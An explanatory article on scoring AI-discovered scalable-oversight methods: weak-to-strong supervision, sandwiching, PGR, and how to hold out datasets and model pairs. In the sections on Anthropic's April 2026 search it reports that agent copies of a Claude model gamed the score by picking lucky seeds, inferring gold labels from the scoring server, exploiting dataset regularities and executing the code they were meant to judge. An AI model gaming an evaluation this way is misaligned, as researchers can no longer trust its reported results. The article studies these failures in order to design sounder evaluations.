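# Holding out whole datasets, model families and task types when scoring discovered oversight methods

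## Oversight methods, the search for them, and the score

Companies that build language models steer them largely by human judgement. People write good answers or pick the better of two, and further training moves the model towards what they approved. This works as long as people can tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight is the research field for cases where they can't, for example because a model has written a million lines of code that nobody has the time or skill to check. An oversight method is any procedure by which a weaker supervisor trains, judges or monitors a stronger model.

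People worry most about a model that is better than every human at its task, but this case is hard to study directly because nobody could mark the model's answers. Researchers instead study scaled-down versions, in which the supervisor is weak but the experimenter knows the right answers. Two well-known versions are weak-to-strong supervision and sandwiching.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

In weak-to-strong supervision, a small model takes the human's place as supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI fine-tuned a small model (trained it further on examples of one task) using correct answers, then had it label new examples. They fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included, and measured how well it did the task. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers. That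 copy's score is the ceiling, roughly what the large model can do under perfect supervision.

The student nearly always outperformed its supervisor, even though it could have learned to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large pretrained model already represents the task well, so the labels only have to elicit what it knows. The size of the improvement depended heavily on the task. On 22 language-processing datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. When predicting which of two chat replies people prefer, students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap.

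Their confidence loss is a good example of an oversight method because it is short and uses no correct answers. The supervisor labels each example with a probability. In the simplest form, as the open-source research group EleutherAI describes it, the method replaces that label with a weighted average of the label and the student's current prediction, with the prediction rounded to 1 (yes) or 0 (no). If the supervisor's label is 0.3, the student's prediction rounds to yes and the two weights are equal, the student trains towards 0.65. The student can therefore keep a confident prediction that conflicts with the supervisor's label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median recovery on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training on the weak labels.

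### Sandwiching

Sandwiching experiments use human participants. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed choosing a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then helping the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. Its running example was health advice from GPT-3, which had been trained on a great deal of medical text but tended to answer like a random internet user. Laypeople would try to get reliable advice from it without help from doctors, who would only mark the result at the end.

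Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. Hired non-experts answered specialised exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU while chatting freely with a dialogue model. The participants got 57% right unaided, the model alone got 66% with the best prompting the researchers tried, and person and model together got 75%. Experts would get an estimated 90%. On reading comprehension under a five-minute limit, the corresponding figures for the participants, the model and the two together were 49%, 67% and 77%. The samples were small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants per task after the researchers dropped one person from each group for doing too well unaided.

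Bowman and colleagues meant free conversation with the model as a trivial baseline, but it has proved hard to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two human studies in which more elaborate forms of assistance brought no overall advantage over simply consulting the model, and its authors knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model that had found one. They add that the model they used was already highly accurate, which leaves a human little to contribute. Whether a task is suitable for sandwiching depends on the model, and a suitable task can stop being so when the model improves.

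### Gold labels

Both designs suit automated search because someone already has the correct answers. The experimenter hides these trusted answers, called gold labels, from the method and the search, and uses them only for scoring. In weak-to-strong work, they come with the dataset, as a mark of right or wrong on each solution or a record of which reply people preferred. In sandwiching, experts supply them, at least in principle. Bowman and colleagues used questions that came with an answer key, so they could measure accuracy against the key instead of relying on expert review. A program can make that comparison as often as needed, with no human present.

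Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, also removed the non-experts from the evaluation. The system under test had to help someone with no software training specify a website. For each of 37 test cases, they prepared a detailed requirements document and hid it from the system. One language model played a user who knew the document but could only answer simple questions about it, and another acted as judge, counting how many of the requirements appeared in the finished specification. The hidden document serves as a gold label. The score is only as sound as the simulated user and the judge, so Zhou and colleagues had to validate both separately.

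Correct answers must be hidden thoroughly from the method, because even small leaks can raise its score. Burns and colleagues found that students start to pick up the supervisor's errors within a single pass through the data, and that stopping training when the score against correct answers peaked improved results significantly. They rightly called this cheating, because a supervisor without gold labels would not know when to stop. EleutherAI instead picked its stopping point using the weak supervisor's labels. In the exam experiment, participants saw the correct answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues list this as a limitation, since much of the difficulty of oversight is finding out whether your approach is reliable without an answer key. Using correct answers to train the weak supervisor and the ceiling is different, because those answers are part of the experimental setup and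 the method never sees them.

Much of the work people want to automate has no gold labels. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks that are hard to supervise, where the output can look compelling and still contain errors that neither humans nor agents notice. Gold labels expose such errors on the tasks that have labels. How well an oversight method works on other tasks has to be inferred from those results, and the inference is shaky if the method has succeeded on only one dataset.

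### Performance gap recovered

The usual score in weak-to-strong work is performance gap recovered, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues defined from the three measurements already described:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor's test accuracy is 0.60, the student's is 0.70 and the ceiling is 0.80, the student has gained 0.10 out of a possible 0.20, so PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it is as good as a model trained on gold labels. The score can fall outside that range. A student at 0.58 would have a PGR of −0.1, and one at 0.82 would have 1.1.

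The ratio puts datasets of different difficulty on one scale, but it depends on the ceiling as much as on the student. If the ceiling had been 0.95, the same 0.10 gain would have scored about 0.29. So if a method also improves the model trained on gold labels, it needs a new ceiling. On chat preferences, Burns and colleagues gave the student extra unsupervised training on the raw conversations. This also helped models trained on gold labels, so they gave the ceiling model the same training, and PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percent. When the supervisor and ceiling scores are close, a small error in any of the three scores changes the ratio a lot.

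Sandwiching results loosely fit the same formula. In the MMLU experiment, the unaided participants (57.2%) correspond to the supervisor, the assisted participants (75.4%) to the student, and the experts (90%) to the ceiling. The score is therefore 18.2/32.8, or about 0.55. The second decimal isn't meaningful because the expert figure is a published guess at what a committee of specialists would score.

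Other searches use ratios that look like PGR but measure something else. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents searched for ways to train out faults such as sycophancy and deception, with no weak supervisor. The paper's "closed fraction" uses the untrained model's score where PGR uses the supervisor's, and the benchmark's perfect score where PGR uses the ceiling. A closed fraction of 1 therefore requires a perfect benchmark score, which a PGR of 1 does not, and scores on the two scales can't be compared.

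### A discovered method is a recipe

A method search produces a set of instructions. In Chen and colleagues' searches, the instructions are a complete program that trains a given model and returns its new weights (the numbers that make up a model). The discovery is the program, not the weights that a particular run produces.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), Anthropic's account of its April 2026 search, gives a simple example. The student trains for two passes on the half of the examples whose labels the weak supervisor was most confident in, then for three more passes on all the examples, with the learning rate (the size of each training step) cut in half. The agents found this method while working on chat preferences, but it will run on any dataset whose weak labels come with a confidence, and on any student that can be fine-tuned.

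That is why one can apply a method to a new dataset or a new pair of models. The trained student is not reused, because a model that has learned to pick the better chat reply is of little use for finding bugs. The whole recipe runs again with a new supervisor, new weak labels, a new student and a new ceiling, and it gets a new PGR. The top half, the two passes and the halved learning rate do carry over. These are hyperparameters that somebody chose because they worked in the setting where the search happened.

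EleutherAI's experiments are a rerun of this kind. The group tested the confidence loss on a different pair of models, with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B, and ran it afresh on each dataset. It beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets where the models' scores had not all reached the maximum. EleutherAI calls the evidence weak (p = 0.135 for the mean effect, 0.079 for the median). It also points out that the original charts had shown little benefit at about these model sizes, so the two results are compatible. The result of nearly 80% that made the method famous came from a much wider gap between supervisor and student.

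### Settings, held-out items and held-out settings

A setting is a combination of a dataset, a task type and a pair of supervisor and student models on which a method can be run and scored. Task type means the kind of work being supervised, such as judging chat replies, checking mathematics or reviewing code. Changing any component creates a new setting, where the method's old score is at best a prediction of its new one.

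A method's gain with one model or task type can be a poor guide to its gain with another. Zhou and colleagues compared one interactive method with ordinary free-form conversation, using three strong models and the same websites, simulated user and judge. The method raised the share of hidden requirements met by 0.17 with GPT-5, by 0.20 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and by only 0.05 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Burns and colleagues saw the same unevenness across task types, and none of their methods worked on all of them. For example, training through a chain of intermediate-sized models helped with chess puzzles but made little difference on the language datasets and none on chat preferences.

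People use "held out" for two different precautions. Held-out items are new examples from a dataset the search used. If a search tunes its methods on pairs of chat replies, the experimenter can keep back a few hundred pairs from the same collection and score the finished student on those. This catches a student that has memorised its training examples, but not a method that fits a quirk of the collection. For example, if the longer reply is usually preferred in that dataset, it will usually be preferred in the held-out pairs too, so a method that amounts to favouring length will pass.

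Held-out settings are datasets, model pairs or task types that the search never touched. There is no reason to expect a trick that exploits the length of chat replies to work on mathematical proofs, so testing the method there has a fair chance of exposing it. Burns and colleagues did a version of this by hand. They checked their methods against correct answers during development, but held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language datasets throughout. Wen and colleagues moved two finished methods from chat preferences to mathematics and code, adjusting only hyperparameters.

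Cotra argued that success across settings should count for something, because if the same tools help less capable people match more capable ones in several domains and at several levels of ability, there is no particular reason to expect the tools to fail once models slightly surpass the best humans. The argument covers only a small step past human level and rests on the absence of a known reason for failure. It also requires that the more capable group's expertise has not made its way into the tools.

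### The two loops of a method search

A method search consists of two nested loops. The inner loop trains a student with one candidate method in a search setting and scores the student against the gold labels. The outer loop uses that score and all earlier ones to select what to try next, which may be a variation on the best method so far, a combination of two methods, or something new. Bowman and colleagues described human research on oversight in the same terms. In their inner loop, non-experts work on the model until they are convinced that it does the task properly, and experts then check whether they were right. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the technique and repeat the process.

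AI agents now run both loops. In Chen and colleagues' searches, five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and read the score before proposing the next.

Even when gold labels are perfectly hidden from the candidates, they influence the method through the outer loop, because they determine every score and therefore which candidates are kept. Chen and colleagues scored roughly 150 methods for each of their winners, and acknowledge that the best of 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. Bowman and colleagues instead wanted techniques that let people get the inner loop right on the first attempt, with no grounded feedback from the outer loop. A supervisor facing a model beyond human ability would be in that position. A method that has been through 150 rounds of feedback in one setting can still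 be tested under that condition by freezing its code and running it once in a setting that none of those rounds used.

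## What the weak-to-strong search of April 2026 found, and what its test data missed

Wen and colleagues asked nine AI agents to find the weak-to-strong training method with the highest PGR. The agents almost solved this problem on the dataset where they searched. Their methods had mixed success elsewhere, and the search's own test data showed little sign of this.

### How the agents searched

The nine agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic. Each worked in its own sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the others, but could post findings to a shared forum and copy other agents' code. The agents could also send predictions to a remote server, which held the gold labels and returned a PGR. They worked for five days, 800 hours in all.

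The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion. Both are open models from Alibaba. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the student was much more capable, the supervisor still beat random guessing on every task, and each training run took under two hours.

The researchers gave each agent a different starting direction, deliberately short and vague. Clark (2026) quotes one in *Import AI 454*, which was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, meaning drawing out what a model already knows without using labels. Another was to reweight the training data, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The agents otherwise decided for themselves what to try. When Wen and colleagues ran the search without starting directions, the agents soon converged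 on a few ideas, and their final PGR was lower, though still almost three times the best human result.

### The three testbeds

Wen and colleagues built three testbeds, one for judging which of two chat replies is better, one for judging whether a solution to a mathematics problem is right, and one for judging whether a program is right. Each testbed has one split for training the supervisor, one for training the student, and two for testing. The in-distribution test split holds new examples from the same source as the training data, and the out-of-distribution test split holds examples from a different source or of a different difficulty.

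| Testbed | Training and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics verification | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, a US school competition |
| Code verification | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The "out-of-distribution" test data differs considerably more from the first test split on chat than on code. On chat, the second test split comes from collections that other people built for another purpose. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) introduced one of them, HelpSteer3, which consists of preferences from human annotators. The other, RewardBench 2, tests whether a model that scores replies ranks the intended best one first, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2*. Its prompts cover subjects such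 as factuality, mathematics and safety. On code, both splits come from TACO, a collection of programming problems, and only the difficulty changes.

Wen and colleagues made sure that a model couldn't solve the tasks just by remembering its pretraining data. In the code testbed, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't guess the label from how hard the problem looked. Most of the existing methods they tried reached a PGR of only about 0.2.

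Wen and colleagues ran the search on chat preference alone. Agents had found ways to score well on mathematics and code without using either the weak labels or the student's abilities, so the researchers kept those two testbeds for checking whether finished methods transferred.

### The result on chat preference

Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers: training the student on all the weak labels, training it only on labels the supervisor was confident in, unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques that helped the supervisor judge. The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23, and the agents reached 0.97.

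With the supervisor at 0.60 and the ceiling at 0.80, as in the earlier example, a PGR of 0.23 would put the student at about 0.65 and a PGR of 0.97 at about 0.79.

Wen and colleagues worried that the agents might raise the score by stacking tricks, which would make a method hard to transfer to other settings and suggest overfitting. So they tracked the length of each method's code and had Claude rate its complexity. Complexity rose with the score at first, then levelled off while the score kept climbing. This is mildly reassuring, but the later gains could also have come from agents picking lucky runs or tuning numbers to the test set, since neither needs more code.

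### How the best methods work

The best method Wen and colleagues describe scored 0.93, and most of its steps use no labels. They don't explain how the method that scored 0.97 works.

The method first shows the student each pair of replies in both orders and records the student's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while it reads. It then uses Contrastive Consistency Search to look for a pattern in those activations that behaves like a judgement of which reply is better, for example by flipping when the replies swap places. The pattern alone doesn't determine which direction means "better", so the method picks the one that agrees with the supervisor on most examples.

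Next, the method weights examples by how trustworthy they appear. An example's weight is the higher of the pattern's and the supervisor's confidences if the two agree, and a small fraction of the lower one if they disagree. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and a fraction of 0.1, the weight is 0.9 if they agree and 0.06 if they disagree. The student then trains for one pass on a sample that favours the heavily weighted examples.

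The last stage uses no labels. The method makes small random changes to the student's trainable weights, then shifts the weights towards the changes that make its predictions more confident and more consistent when the two replies swap places. Suppose the student gives the first reply a 0.9 chance of being better. If it gives 0.1 to the reply that comes first after the swap, its consistency is 1. If it gives 0.9 again, it is probably favouring the first position, and its consistency drops to 0.2. The final prediction combines those of sixteen separately trained students.

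A method called EM Posterior, which scored 0.78, uses the student's knowledge more directly. Before any training, it asks the student which reply is better, using several prompts and showing the replies in both orders. These predictions are zero-shot, meaning the student has seen no examples of the task. The method then estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example, and combines the student's predictions with the supervisor's labels using Bayes' rule.

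Suppose the untrained student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better than reply B, but the supervisor prefers B and is right 70% of the time on examples like this one. A's weight is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and B's is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The probability that A is better is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63, so the method trains the student towards A despite the supervisor's label. It then repeats the estimate twice, using the partly trained student's predictions.

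The remaining methods, which scored 0.62 to 0.75, also sort weak labels by how far to trust them. One keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the way the student already groups similar examples. Another softens the labels on examples from which the student learned little during training. The simplest is the two-phase recipe described earlier, which uses only the supervisor's confidence. Most of these methods work only when the student already knows something about the task.

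### A test set that guided the search

Wen and colleagues report all these scores on held-out test data, and say that the agents' ideas "generalize well" to it. The gold labels for that data stayed outside the agents' sandboxes. But agents could submit to the scoring server as often as they liked and use each score to decide what to try next. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set with an OOD split".

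A validation set is data that researchers use repeatedly to choose between versions of a method during development. The best score on it is too optimistic as a final result because it is the highest of many noisy scores. This is also true of out-of-distribution examples if their scores guide the search. After hundreds of hours, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 were as much a part of the search as HelpSteer was. The 0.97 shows how well the agents could do on this test set with constant feedback from it. It is much weaker evidence of how the same method would score on chat data that had never guided them.

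Repeated submission also let agents exploit chance. A number called a seed controls the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so the same method scores differently with different seeds. If a method's PGR averages 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, the best of twenty runs will score about 0.69 on average, with no improvement in the method. Some agents trained with many seeds and kept the one with the best test score. In an extreme case, an agent used its luckiest model to train the next one and repeated the process.

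### Shortcuts that passed the out-of-distribution split

Picking seeds was one of several ways agents raised the score without finding a better oversight method. On mathematics and code, they found regularities in the data that predicted the gold label. Some of these came from how the testbed was built. For instance, the candidate programs came from several language models, some of which were right more often than others. Agents also worked out a few gold labels from the scores the server returned. On code, some ran the programs the student was supposed to judge.

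Running the programs gives correct answers but bypasses both the supervisor and the student, so the score no longer measures oversight.

None of the authors had predicted these shortcuts. They patched the environment, and agents found other shortcuts. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them. Neither account explains how the detection worked, so it is hard to estimate how many similar entries went undetected.

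The out-of-distribution split could hardly have caught most of this. Picking the best seed by a score that includes the split also fits the choice to that split. Labels inferred from the server are correct on every split, and running a program works just as well on hard problems.

The out-of-distribution test also missed ideas that exploited patterns in the data, which it should have caught. Wen and colleagues report that high-scoring ideas which did this on the mathematics and code datasets also did well on the out-of-distribution data. They write that these tricks, unlike ordinary shortcuts in machine learning, can't be detected simply by testing on such data.

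The way the testbeds were built probably explains this. A shortcut fails on new data only if the pattern it relies on is missing there. The two mathematics splits differ in where the problems come from, and the two code splits differ in how hard the problems are. Wen and colleagues mention no difference in how they gathered the candidate answers. If they used the same procedure for both splits, any patterns it left in one are also in the other. Testing on harder problems can show whether a student copes with them, but it can't expose a shortcut that relies only on those patterns.

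Using a different collection should help more, because other people will have made different accidental choices. This may partly explain why chat preference, which had separate collections in its second split, was harder to game. Wen and colleagues report no dataset regularities that agents exploited there, but this is weaker evidence because they had foreseen none of the other shortcuts.

### The transfer test

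The better evidence comes from the two finished methods that Wen and colleagues transferred to mathematics and code. They allowed hyperparameter tuning but did not let anyone add or remove components.

The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, which presumably means a negative PGR. Wen and colleagues attribute this failure to the method's heavy reliance on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics.

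They don't name the failed method, but EM Posterior fits the description, and the arithmetic above shows how such a failure can happen. In the example, the student's 80% confidence in reply A outweighed the label from a supervisor who was right 70% of the time. If the student's confidence is unfounded, as it may well be on code, the same calculation overturns correct labels as readily as wrong ones, and the student then trains on labels worse than the supervisor's own. On chat preference, the search would not have penalised this reliance on the student's first guesses, because they were good enough to help.

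The best method's 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence for it than its 0.97 on chat. Lucky seeds and leaked labels on the chat test set can't raise a score on mathematics, so the method must work to some extent. But it scored 0.47 on code, so its performance varies a lot between tasks, and anyone who had tested it only on mathematics would have greatly overestimated it.

Still, the test consists of only four scores. Wen and colleagues call the two ideas "representative", whereas Anthropic calls them the two highest-performing methods. The difference matters a little, because the top two ideas by chat score are what a search is likely to return, while picking ideas by judgement might favour those that looked likely to generalise.

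Both new testbeds also involve judging whether a solution is correct, and the same team built them. All four runs used the same two Qwen models, so a method that depended on a peculiarity of that pair would have passed. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, they found no improvement beyond noise. Mathematics and code were new to the methods but not to the researchers, who had already watched agents work on both and had chosen the search dataset in light of what they saw.

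If the method that scored 0.93, or a related one, was the one transferred, its final stage poses a further difficulty. That stage rewards predictions that stay consistent when two replies swap places, but a program marked right or wrong has no second reply to swap with. The stage would need an equivalent, such as asking whether the program is right and then whether it is wrong. Whether that counts as adjusting a hyperparameter or modifying the method is a judgement call, and Wen and colleagues don't describe how they handled the change of format.

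### Which labels guided the tuning

Wen and colleagues also don't say which labels they used to tune the hyperparameters. Tuning requires comparing several versions on the new dataset, and that comparison needs labels.

If they compared versions by their PGR on the test set, the reported scores are the best of several attempts and so somewhat too high. If they used gold labels on other examples from the same dataset, the scores are less inflated, but the tuning relied on knowledge that a real weak supervisor wouldn't have. If they used only the weak supervisor's labels, the test comes close to the situation it is meant to represent. EleutherAI kept four separate splits: gold-labelled examples to train the supervisor, weakly labelled examples to train the student, more weakly labelled examples to decide when to stop, and gold-labelled examples for the final score.

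Public summaries of the released code's documentation don't settle the question. SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research* describes a server that holds the gold labels and scores submissions, which matches the published account. Another summary, the machine-written *Sandbox for Automated Weak-to-Strong AI Alignment Research*, lists a test file, a labelled training file and an unlabelled training file for each dataset, but no separate validation file. The test server would then be the most convenient source of feedback for tuning, but this doesn't show that Wen and colleagues used it that way. Neither summary mentions the transfer runs.

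Any error from picking the best version on the test set is probably too small to reverse the findings. If ten versions of a method were equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.05, picking the best would add about 0.08 on average. Subtracting that would leave the best method at 0.86 on mathematics and 0.39 on code, both still well above 0.2. The error would be larger if scores were noisier or the researchers tried many more versions, and they don't report how many they tried. Anyone repeating the test could remove this doubt by writing down, before any run on the new dataset, which labels they may use for tuning and how many versions they will try.

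According to SourcePulse, the code's documentation warns that the simplest way of running the agents, as a local process, may not isolate them enough to keep them from the gold labels. A score from such a run would mean little, whether on the original testbeds or on new ones.

### Searching over several domains

Wen and colleagues recommend that future searches give agents several domains and datasets to work on, and that researchers then test the resulting ideas on entirely new datasets. They expect the hard part of automated alignment research to shift from having ideas to designing evaluations, meaning data and models on which agents can keep improving a score without overfitting to it.

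Searching over several domains would probably have caught the method that failed on code. If the search had included code, the method's low score there would have counted against it from the start, and an agent might have learned to ignore the student's first guesses where they were unreliable. Tricks that work on a single dataset would also raise an agent's score less.

But adding domains can also add shortcuts. Wen and colleagues left mathematics and code out of the search because agents could game them. Suppose a search rewards the average PGR over all three testbeds. A method that scores 0.5 on each without gaming any of them averages 0.5, while one that scores 0.5 on two and games the third for a score of 1 averages 0.67, so the search would favor the second. Looking at each domain's score separately makes such a jump easier to notice, as does reading the code of any method that does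 much better on one domain than on the others.

Following one lesson also leaves less data for the other, because a dataset that has guided the search can no longer serve as a new one. Wen and colleagues had three testbeds, so searching over two would have left one for testing, and even that one would have had the same supervisor, student and two-way answer format as the two used in the search.

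## Dividing the settings between search, selection and test

Wen and colleagues had too few testbeds to both search and test widely. Anyone planning a method search has to settle this trade-off before the first run, usually by dividing the available settings into search, selection and test groups. Agents can look up scores on the search settings as often as they like. Researchers use the selection settings to choose among a few finished methods. They run the chosen method on the test settings once, at the end, and report that score.

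### The procedure, step by step

1. List every available setting, and measure the weak supervisor and the ceiling on each. Drop any setting where the two are so close that PGR would be mostly noise.
2. Assign each setting to search, selection or test, moving whole datasets, whole model pairs or whole task types.
3. Run the search on the search settings.
4. Freeze the finalists, meaning the few methods that did best in the search. Fix their code, their hyperparameters and any rule for changing those hyperparameters in a new setting.
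5. Run the finalists on the selection settings and keep the best one.
6. Run that method on the test settings and report the result, good or bad.

Splitting one dataset's examples between search and test holds out individual examples but not the dataset. A setting can look new when most of it is familiar. If the search used a chat dataset with one pair of models, using the same dataset with another pair tests the method only on new models.

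Running a method "once" can include several seeds, as long as the researchers fix the number beforehand and report the average. It rules out revising the method after seeing the score. Researchers who do revise it have turned the test settings into selection settings, and they need different settings to test the new version.

The selection settings reduce the bias that comes from picking the best of many scores. Suppose a search tries 150 equally good methods whose scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best score will be about 0.13 too high on average. If the researchers rerun the top three methods on the selection settings, each gets a fresh score, and the best of the three will be only about 0.04 too high on average. The test run removes this remaining bias. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict a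 molecule's activity from its structure, notes that the bias from selection may be negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models.

With very few settings, researchers can skip selection and test whichever method has the highest search score. They lose a chance to discard a winner that works only on the search settings, but the test settings still don't influence which method is chosen.

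Gains found during an automated search can shrink or disappear on labels the search never used. In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents improve programs that predict properties of drug-like molecules, such as how long a drug stays in the body. They then froze each winning program, retrained it from scratch and scored it once on unused labels. On one suite of 22 tasks, the best changes to the model code beat the baseline by 0.041 (about 4%) during the search but by only 0.003 in the final test. On another suite, adding outside data produced a gain of 0.022 during the search but a loss of 0.019 in the final test.

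Ning and colleagues suggest that the first failure was probably due largely to luck, because the model-code winner was the best of 100 trials on a small validation set. They suggest the second arose because the outside data came from laboratory assays unlike those behind the test set. Other gains held up, and one grew from 0.018 to 0.023. The search scores alone did not show which gains would last.

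### Nested cross-validation

Statisticians encountered this problem in cross-validation long before agents ran experiments. Cross-validation splits a dataset into, say, ten parts, trains a model on nine and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set. Many researchers use it to tune a model's hyperparameters, then report the lowest error they found as the error to expect on new data.

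Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, used cross-validation to tune classifiers on artificial data in which the two classes didn't differ. No classifier can do better than guessing on such data, so any apparent skill must come from the tuning. They also tested a nested procedure, in which an inner round of cross-validation tunes the hyperparameters and an outer round measures the error on data that the tuning never used. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Stone had already defined this procedure, and Varma and Simon's paper is valuable for showing how over-optimistic the error estimate from tuning can be.

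In a method search, the whole search corresponds to the inner round of nested cross-validation, including training the students and choosing what to try next. Scoring the frozen method on test settings corresponds to the outer round. The analogy is limited because the ten parts of a dataset are random samples of the same thing, whereas chat preferences and code review are different tasks. Nested cross-validation corrects for lucky choices, but a test on new settings also has to detect methods that depend on peculiarities of the old ones.

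Cawley and Talbot (2010) found in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that low variance in the selection score is at least as important as lack of bias, because researchers can overfit to a noisy score when they choose a model, just as they can overfit when they train one. PGR is especially sensitive to this noise. An error of 0.01 in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.05 if the supervisor and the ceiling are 0.20 apart, but by 0.20 if they are 0.05 apart. So researchers may choose better methods using a selection setting with a wide gap than one that looks more like the intended use but has a narrow gap.

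### What may change in a new setting

A frozen method still has to run on data and models it wasn't designed for. A learning rate that suits a model with four billion parameters may be wrong for one with forty billion, so experimenters may need to adjust it. The retuning allowance states what they may adjust and which labels they may use.

Researchers in domain generalisation have argued about this for years. They train models on data from several sources, such as photographs and drawings, and test them on an unseen source. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) argues that an algorithm is incomplete without a strategy for choosing its hyperparameters. It recommends that researchers who choose hyperparameters on the test domain (oracle selection) say so and limit their access to that domain. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) recounts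 that on Colored MNIST, a benchmark of coloured handwritten digits, most of the specialised methods' gains vanished when researchers stopped using the test environment for selection.

Two methods from the August 2026 study of alignment faults are complete, because anyone can run them on a new model without making further decisions. Both train a model to stick to what it believes when a user pressures it to lie. One, written by a human researcher, saves several versions of the model during training, tests them on prompts that the method generated and kept out of training, and selects the version that contradicts its own beliefs least often. The other, written by an AI agent, fixes every number in its code.

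For weak-to-strong methods, the main choice is between no retuning, tuning on weak labels and tuning on gold labels.

Without retuning, the method runs in the new setting exactly as it ran in the search. A good score is strong evidence that the method generalizes, because nobody used knowledge of the new setting. A poor score is harder to interpret, since the idea may be bad or the learning rate may be wrong for the new setting.

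Tuning on weak labels comes closest to real use, but choosing the version that agrees most with those labels can favour a worse student. Suppose a supervisor gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right. A student that gets 90% right, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the supervisor's, will agree with the supervisor only 66% of the time. A student that copies most of the supervisor's mistakes and gets 75% right can agree 95% of the time. Researchers can check a tuning rule on the search settings, where they can use gold labels to see whether the versions it picks are good, and then freeze the rule along with the rest of the method.

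If the researchers tune on gold labels, a good score shows only that some version of the method works in the new setting. A poor score is strong evidence against the method, because it failed even when tuned on the correct answers. The gold-labelled examples used for tuning should be separate from those used for the final score.

Requiring one choice of hyperparameters for all test settings also helps. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) compared oracle selection with selection on data like the training data to measure how much test information oracle selection leaks. The leak shrank as the number of test domains grew, because a single choice had to suit all of them.

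Researchers can report scores under more than one tuning allowance if they plan to from the start. A method that scores 0.2 without tuning and 0.6 after tuning on gold labels has potential, but it depends on tuning that the supervisor may be unable to do.

### Fixed divisions, rotation and crossed grids

Suppose a team has six datasets and four model pairs, which makes 24 settings. In a fixed division, the team assigns each dataset and each pair to a group once and runs one search. The table shows one such division, with three datasets and two pairs for search, one dataset and one pair for selection, and the rest for testing.

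| | Pairs 1 and 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets 1 to 3 | Search (6 settings) | Selection (3) | Test: new pair (3) |
| Dataset 4 | Selection (2) | Selection (1) | Unused (1) |
| Datasets 5 and 6 | Test: new dataset (4) | Unused (2) | Test: both new (2) |

The strictest test uses only the two settings in the bottom right corner, where both the dataset and the model pair are new. A crossed grid reports results for all four combinations of seen or unseen dataset and seen or unseen model pair. It needs no extra search, only seven more test settings and a fresh run of the method on the six search settings. The three unused settings each combine a dataset from either the selection or test group with a model pair from the other, so they aren't clean enough for testing, and using them for selection would compromise the test.

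The grid helps to explain a poor result. Suppose a method has a PGR of 0.8 when dataset and pair are both familiar, 0.6 on new datasets, 0.7 with a new pair, and 0.2 when both are new. A new dataset lowers the PGR by 0.2 and a new pair lowers it by 0.1, so one might expect about 0.5 when both change. The actual 0.2 shows that the method still works fairly well with either change alone but poorly with both. Wen and colleagues' transfer test covered only one of the new cells, the one with new datasets and a familiar pair.

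A method can transfer much better to new datasets than to new models. In *MODELLENS*, Cai, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained a system on published results to predict how models will rank on a dataset. Its rank correlation with the actual rankings, where 1 is perfect, was 0.868 when it filled in missing combinations of models and datasets it already had results for, 0.745 on new datasets, and only 0.402 on new models. Oversight methods may not show the same pattern, since predicting rankings is a different problem from overseeing a model, but testing only on new datasets would have made this system look much more general than it was.

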